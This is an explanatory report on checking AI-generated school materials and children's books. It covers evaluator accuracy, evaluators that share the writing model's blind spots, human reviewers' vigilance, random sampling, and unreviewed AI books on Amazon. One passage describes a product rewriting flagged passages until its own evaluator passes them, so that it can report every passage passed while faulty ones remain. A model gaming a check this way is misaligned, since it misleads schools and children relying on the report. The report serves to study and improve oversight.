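Its Grade Level Appropriateness evaluator estimates which grade band could read an informational text without help. The model uses the text's Flesch-Kincaid score, word count, structure, language, purpose and assumed knowledge. It returns a grade band with reasons, a second band that could read the text with support, and suggestions for that support, such as teaching a hard word beforehand.

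The evaluator's first version came out in September 2025. According to Learning Commons' *About this evaluator*, it chose the right band for 70 of 86 texts (81 percent), making it 58 percent more accurate than a simple prompt. The simple prompt must therefore have got about 44 right, so the work on the rubric and instructions made a large difference.

The 81 percent figure is based on only 86 texts, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88 percent. The texts came from a public research collection and from the Common Core's published list of examples for each grade. The model may have seen some of those examples, with their grade bands, during training. The texts are also well-known works by human authors, so the evaluator might do worse on generated passages. The page doesn't show how far off the 16 wrong answers were, which matters because a text three bands too hard is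 useless to a child, whereas a text that misses by one band is only a nuisance.

Learning Commons updated the evaluator on 27 August 2026. *Grade Level Appropriateness* lists only "minor prompt updates" in its release history, but the evaluator now uses Gemini 3.6 Flash instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Learning Commons warns that changing the model or its settings may reduce accuracy. The newer model could well be better, but the page gives no accuracy figure for it, and the old figure of 81 percent shouldn't be assumed to apply. A company that relies on the evaluator should test it on a few hundred of its own passages.

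Teachers can also use the evaluator in the editor of Eduaide, a lesson-writing tool, and apply its suggestions with one click. Learning Commons' *Generate, evaluate, and refine* (2026) reports that teachers also began checking materials they had written themselves. The evidence that this improves the materials is still anecdotal. The two organisations plan to track whether teachers edit or recheck a text after seeing the result.

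### Oak's evaluator and its teachers

Oak National Academy launched its lesson assistant, Aila, in September 2024. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes the evaluator Oak built to check Aila's lessons. It used GPT-4o to score each lesson on 24 criteria, 19 on a scale from 1 to 5 and five as true or false. The criteria included whether answers were factual, whether the level suited the pupils' age, whether the text contained Americanisms, and whether the final quiz tested the lesson's main points.

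Oak ran the evaluator on 4,985 lessons. Users had made 2,249 of them with Aila, and Aila had produced the other 2,736 in one go, without user input or an existing Oak lesson to work from.

The team then compared the evaluator with teachers on one criterion that had scored badly: whether the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question were close enough to the right one to make pupils think. For example, one question asked what the Atacama Desert is known for. The right answer was "Being one of the driest places on Earth", and the wrong ones were "Its large rainforest", "Its snowy mountains" and "Its tropical beaches". A pupil could pick the odd one out without knowing anything about deserts.

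Twenty Oak teachers, with an average of 14 years' experience, scored questions in their own subjects. The team excluded one teacher's scores, which left 311 questions. The evaluator was much stricter than the teachers. One question asked what type of government France had immediately after the Revolution, and the options were a constitutional monarchy (the expected answer), a democratic republic, an absolute monarchy and a socialist state. The teacher gave it 4. The evaluator gave it 2 because the four systems were fundamentally different, which is true but is no reason to mark the question down.

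The problem was partly the instructions, which asked for "minimally different" answers. Clark and colleagues rewrote them to ask whether the wrong answers were plausible, belonged to the same category and had a similar form, and added examples that teachers had scored. The evaluator then gave the French question a 4.

| Evaluator compared with the teacher | Original instructions | Revised instructions |
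|---|---|---|
| Same score | 19% | 27% |
| Same score or one point apart | 50% | 61% |
| Evaluator's score lower | 75% | 62% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement improved, but 0.32 is still weak. That figure may also be slightly inflated, because some of the scored questions became examples in the new instructions, which the team seems to have tested on the same 311 questions.

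Differences between the teachers may account for some of the disagreement, since an evaluator can't agree closely with teachers who don't agree with each other. Only one teacher scored each question, so nobody knows how often two teachers would have agreed. When the 12 experts in Dong and colleagues' study scored the same videos, their agreement on a similar scale was only 0.38.

Clark and colleagues argue that it is better for an evaluator to be too strict than too lenient, because it will flag more possible problems. That is reasonable if people have time to check the flags. The comparison also covered only one of the 24 criteria, so it gives no evidence on how well the evaluator judged facts or suitability. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably agree with the teachers more often.

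### What the evaluator's verdicts mean for a batch

An evaluator with 81 percent accuracy can flag more sound passages than faulty ones when faults are uncommon. Suppose a hypothetical publisher has 1,000 passages, of which 100 are faulty, and the evaluator correctly judges 81 percent of the faulty passages and 81 percent of the sound ones. It would flag 81 faulty passages and 171 sound ones, and miss 19 faulty ones.

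It therefore flags 81 of the 100 faulty passages and 171 (19 percent) of the 900 sound ones. Only about a third of the 252 flagged passages are faulty. Of the 748 passages it passes, 19 are faulty.

The evaluator is still useful because a person can read the 252 flagged passages in 21 hours instead of all 1,000 in 83. Of the passages it passed, 2.5 percent are faulty, compared with 10 percent of the original batch. But a reader who sees two false alarms for every real fault may start to skim.

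The balance changes with the quality of the batch, even though the evaluator stays the same.

| Faulty passages in 1,000 | Flagged | Share of flagged passages that are faulty | Faulty passages that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 376 | 65% | 57 |
| 100 | 252 | 32% | 19 |
| 10 | 196 | 4% | 2 |

As models write better passages, a larger share of the evaluator's flags will be false. In the last row, a person would read 196 flagged passages to find 8 faulty ones. An evaluator for a good generator therefore needs to be much more accurate on sound passages than one for a bad generator. Developers should report how often the evaluator catches faulty passages separately from how often it flags sound ones, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show the difference.

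### When the writer and the evaluator make the same mistake

The calculation assumed that the evaluator was equally likely to catch every fault. That assumption fails if the evaluator is the model that wrote the passages, or a closely related one. For example, a model that has learned that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases will write that mistake into a passage and then fail to flag it.

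Suppose 30 of the 100 faults come from misconceptions that the writer and the evaluator share, and the evaluator catches none of them. It still catches 81 percent of the other 70, or about 57, so 43 faulty passages pass instead of 19. Nobody would notice from the flags alone, because the evaluator would flag 228 passages instead of 252, and the publisher might take the drop as a sign of quality.

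Using one model to both write and evaluate material is common and convenient. According to the UK government's record of Aila, *Oak National Academy*, the tool ran on GPT-4o, the same model family as Oak's evaluator. Oak reduced the risk that the evaluator would miss Aila's mistakes by telling Aila to work from existing Oak lessons and by having its teachers check some of the evaluator's scores. Comparing an evaluator's scores only with labels on human-written texts would not reveal this problem, because those texts contain human mistakes rather than a model's.

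The faults the evaluator misses matter more when a product uses the evaluator to improve its own output. A company could have the model rewrite every flagged passage until the evaluator passes it. If the rewrites were no better or worse than first drafts, all 1,000 passages would eventually pass, but about 25 would still be faulty, or about 56 with the shared misconceptions. The company could then truthfully report to the school that every passage passed the check. Clark and colleagues planned a similar "improvement agent" that would use the evaluator's feedback to improve a lesson before a teacher sees it. It would also suggest parts for the teacher to check carefully, which is a good precaution.

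Reviewing with more than one model helps catch more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology research papers and gave the papers to several leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93, so some caught errors that others missed. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms. Combining the systems' flags also combines their mistaken ones, so the 93 may have come with many complaints about sound passages.

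All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The alphabet worksheet with a missing letter could therefore pass several AI reviewers. One way to catch omissions is to have the evaluator list what the page should contain before reading it, then compare the list with the page.

### How well people catch errors

Most studies of people checking AI output involve university students, trainees or small groups of teachers. These studies suggest that people find the kinds of faults they have learned to look for and miss many others.

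*VArsity* (2025) describes 30 power engineering students whose task was to find the errors in a ChatGPT solution containing three mistakes. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. One student solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong result, and then didn't know how to proceed.

In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024), 39 trainee physics teachers in Germany judged learning goals and tasks written by GPT-3.5. All of them objected to the goal that pupils should "understand" sound as a wave, because a teacher can't directly measure understanding. German teaching courses emphasise that goals should be measurable. But 38 of the trainees failed to notice that the tasks had no real-life context, which was the point of the exercise. Although GPT-3.5 is obsolete, trainees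 may still notice the first kind of fault and miss the second.

Dong and colleagues came closest to testing how a reviewer would work alongside an automated evaluator. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

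The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted scores and 10 percent of the correct ones. They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors. After the experts saw the AI's genuine scores, their own scores moved closer to the researchers' reference scores, although the improvement was smaller when the reference left out the AI's comments.

People also check less carefully when the machine is usually right. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed 55 percent of the events it failed to report, and did worse than people without an aid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took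 extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

Good models make the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because errors become rare. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms where human tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, as it drafted their messages to pupils. The tutors flagged factual errors in only 5 of 3,617 drafts. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. At that rate, a tutor would read more than 700 good drafts for each bad one. The tutors may have missed some errors, but the rate would be impressive even if they missed half.

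Knowing the subject and the class helps reviewers a great deal. In *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026), an educator reviewing an AI-written lesson noticed that its worked example, about choosing where to buy a drink, misapplied the lesson's method. The educator also had to find the official definition of a policy term because the model hadn't given one.

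One teacher in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) generated a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. The teacher kept using AI for tests and said that checking them against the textbook made this worthwhile. Another teacher warned that AI can put incorrect content into a polished structure, and that a teacher without a grounding in the subject would pass it on.

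### How long checking takes

Checking AI-generated material carefully takes more time than generating it, and the total time depends on how much material there is. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a first-year economics course in London whose lecturer used an AI tool to turn slides and readings into weekly podcasts, answers to common questions, and study guides. The first drafts were usable but not good enough to release. A graduate teaching assistant compared everything with the course documents and regenerated weak parts. Each weekly set took about 30 minutes, mostly for checking.

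Checking all five weeks of university notes took about 2.5 hours, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students. The same check would take 6 minutes per pupil for a class of 25, and a page written for one child would need the full checking time for that child alone. Checking therefore takes the least time per child when many children use the material, which is also how publishers can afford editors. These figures are one assistant's own estimates, and they may not apply to primary-school worksheets.

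Short texts take less time. At ASCD's figure of five minutes to edit a decodable text, a teacher who made five a week would spend 25 minutes on them. Oak told its teachers to expect about ten minutes for ten lessons or parts of lessons, but they were judging one criterion at a time. At a minute per criterion, judging all 4,985 lessons on all 24 criteria would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, so Oak could hardly have done it without an automated evaluator.

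Schools can reduce the work of reviewing by having somebody check each lesson once for many classes. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes this arrangement in Indian schools. Curators first fixed wrong answers and rewrote shallow learning objectives in AI-written lesson plans, and each correction reached every classroom that used the plan. Teachers could then concentrate on adapting the plans to their own pupils, which only they could do.

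Leaving learners to check the material themselves is usually a bad idea. In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), 7 of 18 university students said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong. Dang and Nguyen argue that weak students suffer most because they lack the knowledge that checking requires. In their study, podcasts and study guides that students did not have to check themselves mainly benefited those with low marks. But the other half of the course received no new material, so the gain may have come from the extra material rather than from the removal of checking. The argument applies more strongly to primary school children, who know even less than a struggling economics student.

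### What a random sample can show

Sampling lets a publisher learn about a large batch by reading a small part of it. Suppose a reviewer picks 300 items at random from a batch of 10,000, reads them carefully, and finds no errors. If 1 percent of the items were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. A higher error rate would make a clean sample less likely still. So the reviewer can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 percent.

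A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of items in the clean sample.

| Items read, all sound | True error rate probably below | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2.5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

The size of the batch hardly affects how informative a sample is, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample. Sampling therefore suits big batches well, since a sample of 300 worksheets is about as informative for a batch of a million as for one of 10,000.

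The result applies to the batch as a whole and doesn't show that any particular page is correct. An error rate just under 1 percent would leave almost 100 faulty items among the 9,700 that nobody read. A teacher who uses one of those items can reasonably expect it to be correct, but the sample doesn't show whether that item is faulty. This is acceptable for a practice worksheet, where a wrong answer causes ten minutes of confusion, but it would be a poor basis for approving a page that tells children which mushrooms are safe to eat.

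Reviewers also have to catch the errors in the sample. If they notice only 44 percent of them, as in Dong and colleagues' experiment, finding no errors in a sample of 300 would show only that the true error rate is probably below about 2.3 percent. A publisher can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting a few known errors in the sample and counting how many they find.

The sample must also be random, because the first 300 items, or the 300 that the company puts forward, may be better than the rest. Errors also tend to cluster in certain kinds of text. MagicSchool's third-grade texts were at the right level far more often in social studies than in science. Suppose first-grade science makes up 5 percent of a batch, one in ten of those passages is faulty, and the rest of the batch has no errors. The overall error rate is only 0.5 percent, and a sample of 300 would include about 15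 first-grade science passages. There is a 21 percent chance that all 15 would be sound. Yet a six-year-old reading one science passage a week would get a faulty one every ten weeks on average. It is much better to take a separate sample from each subject and grade band, with a larger one where errors are likely.

Correcting only the faulty pages that a reviewer finds in a sample does little to improve the batch. Two faulty pages in a sample of 300 suggest about 67 in a batch of 10,000, and the error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.1 percent. The publisher needs to find the cause, fix or regenerate everything it affects, and then draw a fresh sample. Material produced with a new model or new instructions counts as a new batch and needs its own sample. When pages are generated live, reviewers can sample only those that children have already read, so sampling can prompt a repair but cannot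 prevent the first harm.

### Combining code, models and people

These methods work best when used from cheapest to most expensive, with human review last. Ordinary code can check every item consistently and at almost no cost for clear-cut errors, such as a wrong sum, an untaught letter pattern or a misspelled state on a map. ASCD mentions an AI that wrongly reported that "sled" has no short "e" sound, a mistake that a pronouncing dictionary wouldn't make.

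An automated evaluator then checks the remaining items and flags any that may be too hard, badly explained or unsuitable. Where possible, it should use a different model from the one that wrote the material. People read the flagged items and a random sample of those that passed.

The same illustrative batch of 1,000 passages contains 100 faulty ones. In this example, code finds 40 of the faulty passages without any false alarms, and the publisher removes them. The evaluator has the same 81 percent accuracy as before, and the reviewers recognise every fault they read.

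| Step | Passages examined | Faulty passages found | Faulty passages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks everything | 1,000 | 40 | 60 |
| Evaluator flags, people read the flagged ones | 960, of which people read 220 | 49 | 11 |
| People read a random sample of the rest | 100 of 740 | 1 or 2 | About 10 |

Human reviewers would read 320 passages instead of 1,000, which would take about 27 hours instead of 83, and the share of faulty passages would fall from 10 percent to about 1. The 1 percent figure assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. If they caught only 44 percent, nearly 40 faulty passages would remain, and improving the reviewers would then help children more than improving the evaluator.

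A publisher short of money should still keep the random sample. It finds few faults itself, but it is the only step that can reveal what the evaluator misses. With 11 faulty passages among the 740 that passed, a sample of 100 should contain one or two. If the reviewers find five or six, the publisher should suspect that the evaluator makes the same mistakes as the writing model, and should stop relying on its passes until the cause is known.

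Reviewers should read the sampled and flagged passages mixed together, without knowing which is which, and see the evaluator's verdict only after making their own. Otherwise they will probably hurry through anything the evaluator has already passed. Dong and colleagues had experts score each video before seeing the AI's opinion. When the AI's score contained a planted error and the experts later revised their own, only 17 percent of the revisions moved towards the error.

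The scheme suits publishers, districts and companies that produce a fixed batch. A teacher with one worksheet has no batch to sample, and is probably best off running the free checks, then reading the page and working out the answers as a pupil would.

### Whether the teacher stays in control

The companies' claim that their AI supports teachers rather than replacing them is true in practice only if teachers see the material before pupils do, know enough to find its faults, have time to check it, and can change it easily. Products can be designed to show teachers the material first and make it easy to change, but whether teachers have the knowledge and time to check it depends on them and their school.

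The British tutoring trial met all four fairly well. A tutor saw each of LearnLM's drafts and could edit it. This shows that people can control live generation, but a tutor has to be present, which removes much of the saving that attracts schools to these products.

The best evidence on lesson planning is a trial of Aila in the autumn term of 2025. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*, it involved 464 teachers in 108 schools. For ten weeks, including half-term, one group could use Aila and the other could not. Both groups could use other AI tools, but neither was supposed to look for new resources on Oak's website. Teachers in the Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the other group. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse than the other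 group's.

This is encouraging because many of the teachers adapted Aila's lessons before using them and still saved time. But the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* also reports that the group used Aila for only about 7 percent of lessons in an average week, and less as the trial went on. For a primary teacher with 20 to 25 lessons a week, that is one or two lessons, few enough to check properly. The trial doesn't show what would happen if the same teacher generated ten a week.

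The teachers who gained most were new to the profession or less confident in their subject or their teaching. They are also the least likely to notice a bad draft. Common Sense Media tested AI teacher assistants and found that they might not suit novice teachers without training and guidance (Education Week, 2025). A school could let new teachers use AI freely but ask an experienced colleague to read what they generate for the first few months.

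The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that teachers will make fewer corrections if approving a worksheet takes one click and correcting it takes five minutes. The claim that teachers are in control is most convincing when the product highlights its least certain sentences, shows the source for each fact, and lets teachers edit directly on the page.

A teacher can reject a worksheet, but this protects quality only if the teacher notices what is wrong with it. A curriculum lead could easily test whether teachers do by putting ten known errors into 50 generated worksheets, asking teachers to review them as usual, and counting the errors they miss. If they missed most of them, the school would know that a teacher's approval can't replace an earlier check.

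Dang and Nguyen's students trusted the label "AI-generated and academically verified" because they knew the assistant who had done the checking. The researchers warn that such a label may stay on the material after the checking has become hasty, particularly if the volume grows faster than the hours set aside to check it. They recommend recording who checked what and when. A principal could then see, for example, if a teacher had approved 40 worksheets in two minutes, which is too little time to read them.

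## Children's books and lessons sold without prior review

A parent who buys a self-published picture book usually can't find out whether anybody read it before it went on sale, whereas a principal can find out which teacher approved a worksheet. Many of these books come from Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service. The seller uploads a file, and Amazon sells it as an ebook or prints a copy when someone orders it. Amazon has about two-thirds of the world's ebook market (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*), so its rules matter more than any other store's.

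### From upload to sale

Suppose a seller has a chatbot write a 60-page paperback about the Moon for children aged six to nine, and one page wrongly attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow.

The seller starts by opening an account. Amazon announced in July 2024 that it might ask sellers for a photo of a government ID, and Kill Zone Blog's *Photo ID May Now be Required to Publish on Amazon KDP* reproduces the notice. The seller may also have to take a selfie, and the check typically takes about 30 seconds, according to Amazon KDP's *Verify your identity*. Amazon doesn't require the identity check of everyone. A publisher considering a new author would also want to know what the person understands about the Moon.

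The seller next enters the book's details, which under Amazon KDP's *Metadata Guidelines for Books* can include a pen name, up to three categories and a reading age. The age is optional, but a children's book without one may not qualify for the children's categories and won't appear in searches by age. Amazon's help pages don't mention any check that the text suits that age. The "6–9" on the Moon book is therefore the seller's own estimate, whereas a publisher would have asked a developmental editor and a teacher.

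The seller must then declare any text, images or translations that an AI tool created, even after heavy editing. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* exempts authors who wrote the book themselves and used AI only to improve it or to suggest ideas. The Moon seller therefore has to declare the book even after rewriting every page, but an author who believes the shadow myth and writes without AI does not have to declare anything.

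Amazon doesn't show buyers the answer, as Reimers and Waldfogel point out. The rule hasn't changed since September 2023. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared 94 archived copies of the page with the live one after an article for independent authors claimed that Amazon had tightened the rule.

The seller uploads the manuscript and can preview it on screen. For ebooks, Amazon's software warns the seller if the file doesn't match the description. Proof copies of printed books are optional, according to Amazon KDP's *Create a Book*, so a seller could put the Moon paperback on sale without ever seeing a printed copy.

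Amazon then reviews the book for formatting and compliance with its content rules, according to Amazon KDP's *Publishing & Review*. It uses machine learning, other automation and human reviewers, but doesn't publish how many books its human reviewers look at. The rules cover illegal and offensive material, copyright, misleading descriptions and content that typically disappoints customers, which might include deformed pictures. No rule requires a nonfiction book to be true, so the page about the Earth's shadow is allowed.

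Most books go live within about three business days, though a new account's first paperback or hardcover may take up to six days. Journals and notebooks can currently take three to four weeks because so many people submit them. Amazon KDP's *Timelines* also lists a wait of nine to ten business days before customers can read a sample of a printed book, so the Moon book's earliest buyers may have only its cover and description to judge it by.

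| Step on KDP | What Amazon checks | Publisher's check that the book skips |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | The seller's identity, in some cases | An editor's view of what the author knows |
| Entering details | Rules on titles, keywords and categories | Developmental editor and teacher reviewer |
| Declaring AI content | No check described | An editor who can ask for sources |
| Uploading | Whether an ebook matches its description | Copy editor and proofreader |
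| Review | Formatting and content rules | Subject expert |
| Sale | Complaints, after buyers make them | Classroom trial |

Amazon also limits how many new titles a seller can create. In 2023 the limit was three a day, and Amazon told sellers it had not seen a spike in publishing, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP will limit daily number of new titles*. Later the limit was ten a week. Bill Johns, who has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on sale, tried to reach it, according to Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*. In September 2026 Amazon cut the limit to two titles per format a week, Holloway (2026) reports in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*.

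A seller at the new limit can still publish 104 books a year, each as an ebook, a paperback and a hardcover. Johns would need more than four years to list 445 books at that pace, so the cut should slow the biggest producers, though sellers with many titles can ask for an exception. The cut does not affect a seller who lists one bad encyclopedia.

### What people have found on Amazon

In a week of searching, Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception, found 517 nonfiction children's books that seemed to be partly or fully AI-generated. Many were biographies of famous people, a genre with bestselling series to imitate and plenty of online text for a chatbot to draw on. The books had glaring errors on their covers, reviews that looked fake or were extremely negative, and prolific authors with artificial profile pictures. Some sellers were paying to advertise them.

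Indicator sent its list to Amazon, which had removed 198 of the books by the time the article came out. Amazon removes books for breaking its content rules, which allow the use of AI if the seller declares it. The removals therefore don't confirm that AI made those 198 books, and the other 319 may have been generated and within the rules, or still awaiting a decision. The total of 517 also doesn't measure how common such books are, because Indicator went looking for suspicious ones. The removals are much better evidence about Amazon's review, because all 517 books had been on sale and Amazon found grounds to remove 38 percent of them once an outsider supplied a list.

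Few of these searches looked beyond the covers, but the blogger lcamtuf did in *AI children's books, body horror edition*. After listing about 220 children's books that appeared to be AI-generated, to show how alike they looked, lcamtuf bought a children's encyclopedia that was the top seller in its Amazon category. Its pictures included animals that merged with trees. Most of the listed books were published in the middle of 2026, so the fault wasn't left over from early image generators.

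This is one book out of 220, bought by somebody who expected it to be bad. The post reproduces the worst pictures without counting the good ones, and it includes no check of the text. The case is still useful because the book reached the top of its category despite faults that were obvious to anyone who turned the pages.

In July 2026 WIRED reported on parents who had received books starring their own children, which relatives had made with AI services. A father of two said his were so long and wordy that, after one reading, each child asked for *Little Blue Truck* instead. Another parent received two Mother's Day stories that were identical except for the child. WIRED also mentions unlabelled AI-produced books that parents bought on Amazon, and puzzles full of mistakes. The article relies on a handful of families, two of them anonymous, and has no figures on how many books are faulty. Most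 of its examples are gifts from relatives, not books listed by strangers.

WIRED compares AI-generated children's books with the "Me Books" of the 1970s and 1980s, whose publisher inserted a child's name and other details into one of several prewritten stories. An editor could check each of those stories once for all families, which isn't possible when a service writes a new story for each child. Two of the AI book companies didn't respond to WIRED, and a third, Imagitime, replied that a team of writers and illustrators also does part of the editing.

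Bad children's books also reach libraries. Sondra Eklund, who selects children's books for a large public library system, ordered a book about rabbits from a publisher called Bold Kids. According to the book, a doe is a baby rabbit, a buck is a mother, and rabbits can make their own clothes. *Children's Books To Really Avoid*, a post on the education blog curmudgucation, includes Eklund's account. The blogger found almost a thousand Bold Kids titles, none with a named author, and suspects the company uses AI. But the earliest title found dates from September 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so the company produced its first books some other way. A ban on AI books might not have kept the rabbit book out of the library.

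### How large the problem is

The best figures on volume come from the economists Reimers and Waldfogel, who collected data on about ten million English-language ebooks that Amazon released between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon disputes growth on that scale but would not share its own numbers, according to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026).

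About 2.4 times as many new children's ebooks came out in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022. The increase was larger for self-help (5.3 times) and travel (9.1 times). Reimers and Waldfogel also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books from all categories through a commercial AI detector. Of the 30 categories, children's books had the second-lowest share of books with detected AI text, after comics.

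That is only partly reassuring, because the detector analyzed only text, so a picture book with a human-written story and generated illustrations counted as human. The data also cover only ebooks, and families buy many picture books in print. Still, the children's category was already so large that Amazon's search gave its monthly totals only to the nearest 10,000. Even if all 517 of Indicator's books had come out in a single month, they would have been a small minority. Families who choose books by their covers may see them more often than that suggests, because their sellers can pay for a place in the search results.

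Jonker (2024), in *The Tidal Wave of A.I. Children's Books is Upon Us*, found that AI-generated books were most common in the categories for stories that teach a lesson. When a friend of Jonker, a school librarian in Michigan, searched Amazon for a picture book about patience, the results included a cover that misspelled "patience" and a hand with six fingers. A parent who searches for a narrow topic may therefore see a much worse selection than the average for all children's books.

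### Why reviews, rankings and advertisements don't replace an editor

Customers can warn one another, and they seem to notice quality. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, books with detected AI text averaged 4.22 stars and 5.9 ratings, while human-written books averaged 4.46 stars and 81.9 ratings. The economists think star ratings may help readers choose from the larger selection.

Customer reviews work best when the buyer is also the reader. Someone who buys a dull thriller can stop after a chapter, leave one star and choose better next time. lcamtuf observes that relatives and family friends often buy children's encyclopedias as gifts and judge them by their covers. They may leave five stars before the child has opened the book. A child who wrongly learns from it that a doe is a baby rabbit won't write a review, and may not discover the mistake for years.

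Ratings also come after the harm. An editor reads the Moon book before any child does, but a one-star review requires at least one family to buy it, notice the mistake and complain. A book with five or six ratings has hardly been checked. A seller with a bad rating can also list a new book under another pen name, which takes little effort when a chatbot does the writing.

Rankings measure sales. A book can lead a narrow category on modest sales, and the seller chooses the categories. In a study of adult fiction, researchers, including one affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran 14,419 self-published genre books through the same AI detector. Books with AI text in more than a quarter of the manuscript made up 20 percent of titles but 12 percent of copies sold, according to Krass. One of them sold over 80,000 copies in a year. The study covers romance, fantasy, thrillers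 and similar books but no children's nonfiction, so its percentages can't be applied there. It does show that a generated book can reach a high rank, and a high rank is even weaker evidence of accuracy when the buyer never reads the text.

An advertisement shows only that somebody paid for the space. Indicator notes that Amazon earns money from selling the book, advertising it and sometimes printing it. Amazon therefore has less reason than a school board to reject a weak book, although it has a reputation to protect and the new weekly limit reduces its sales somewhat.

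### Teachers Pay Teachers

Teachers Pay Teachers also lets sellers list lessons without an editor's approval. The important difference is that the buyer is a teacher, who usually knows the subject and the class and looks at the page before copying it. If an alphabet worksheet lacks a letter, a trained adult could notice before the children do.

Yet popularity is a poor guide to quality there too. In 2019 Morgan Polikoff and Jennifer Dean published *The Supplemental Curriculum Bazaar* for the Fordham Institute, an education think tank. Expert reviewers examined more than 300 of the most downloaded high school English materials on Teachers Pay Teachers and two other lesson websites. They judged nearly two-thirds unfit for use or probably not worth using.

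The study covers only one high school subject, although the site is most popular with elementary teachers, and it combines three websites. It is a useful baseline because it predates ChatGPT. People wrote those lessons, so a marketplace without editors had a serious quality problem before generated material arrived. A later study by Aguilar, Silver and Polikoff analysed the descriptions of 500,000 lessons on the site, but not the lessons themselves. It found that most were for kindergarten to grade 5 and that few referred to the Common Core standards.

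No study seems to have measured how many lessons on the site are now AI-generated, or whether they are worse than the others. But teachers buy lessons there mainly because another teacher has tried them with a class, and generated lessons undermine that reason. A teacher can generate an untested worksheet for free, so a seller who lists hundreds of them under a teacher's name is charging for classroom experience that didn't go into them.

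### Labels that buyers can see

The easiest remedy would be for Amazon to publish the declarations of AI use it already collects. A buyer choosing between two encyclopedias would then know that an AI tool had drawn the pictures in one of them, and could examine it more closely. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, wants the law to require such disclosure.

The main objection is that a label depends on the seller's honesty. If labelled books sell less well, sellers have a reason not to declare that they used AI, and honest sellers lose sales to those who lie. Buyers may also assume that any book without a label was made by a person. According to Macquarie University, some websites that generate picture books mark them as AI-made, but others let users with advanced accounts remove the mark.

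A label based on Amazon's definition would also not show whether anyone had checked the book. A retired astronomer who drafted a Moon book with AI and then corrected every line would get the same label as somebody who never read their AI draft, while the rabbit book would get no label if a person wrote it. A more informative label would also state whether a named person had checked the facts, although that too would depend on the seller's honesty.

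Amazon could use a detector to catch false declarations. Reimers and Waldfogel's results suggest that the better detectors work well on long passages. Theirs found almost no AI text in books from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, and it was nearly perfect on medium and long texts in a comparison they cite.

Even so, a small error rate would affect many people. The number of human-written ebooks has stayed at about 100,000 a month, so a detector that wrongly flagged one in 500 of them as AI-generated would flag about 200 every month. Picture books are harder to check because they may contain only a few hundred short, repetitive words, and a text detector can't assess the illustrations.

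A false accusation could seriously harm an author. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, July 2026) describes authors who lost their whole account, with all their books and unpaid royalties, after an email that gave a vague reason or none. AI may not have been the cause in these cases, but they show what can happen to an author when an automated system or a hurried reviewer makes a mistake. A detector's result would be a reasonable ground for asking the seller to show drafts or sketches, but a poor ground for removing the book.

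### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make AI generators to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Businesses that use AI must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video of people, places or things. They must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

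The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. Both dates have passed, but it is too early for evidence on whether companies comply.

The rules will probably do little directly for a parent with a picture book. Cartoon animals don't count as deepfakes, and a chapter on rabbits hardly counts as text on a matter of public interest, although a realistic picture of an owl that never existed might be covered. The rules for users exempt personal use, so they don't apply to a grandmother who makes a book as a gift. None of these duties requires a bookshop to put a label on its page.

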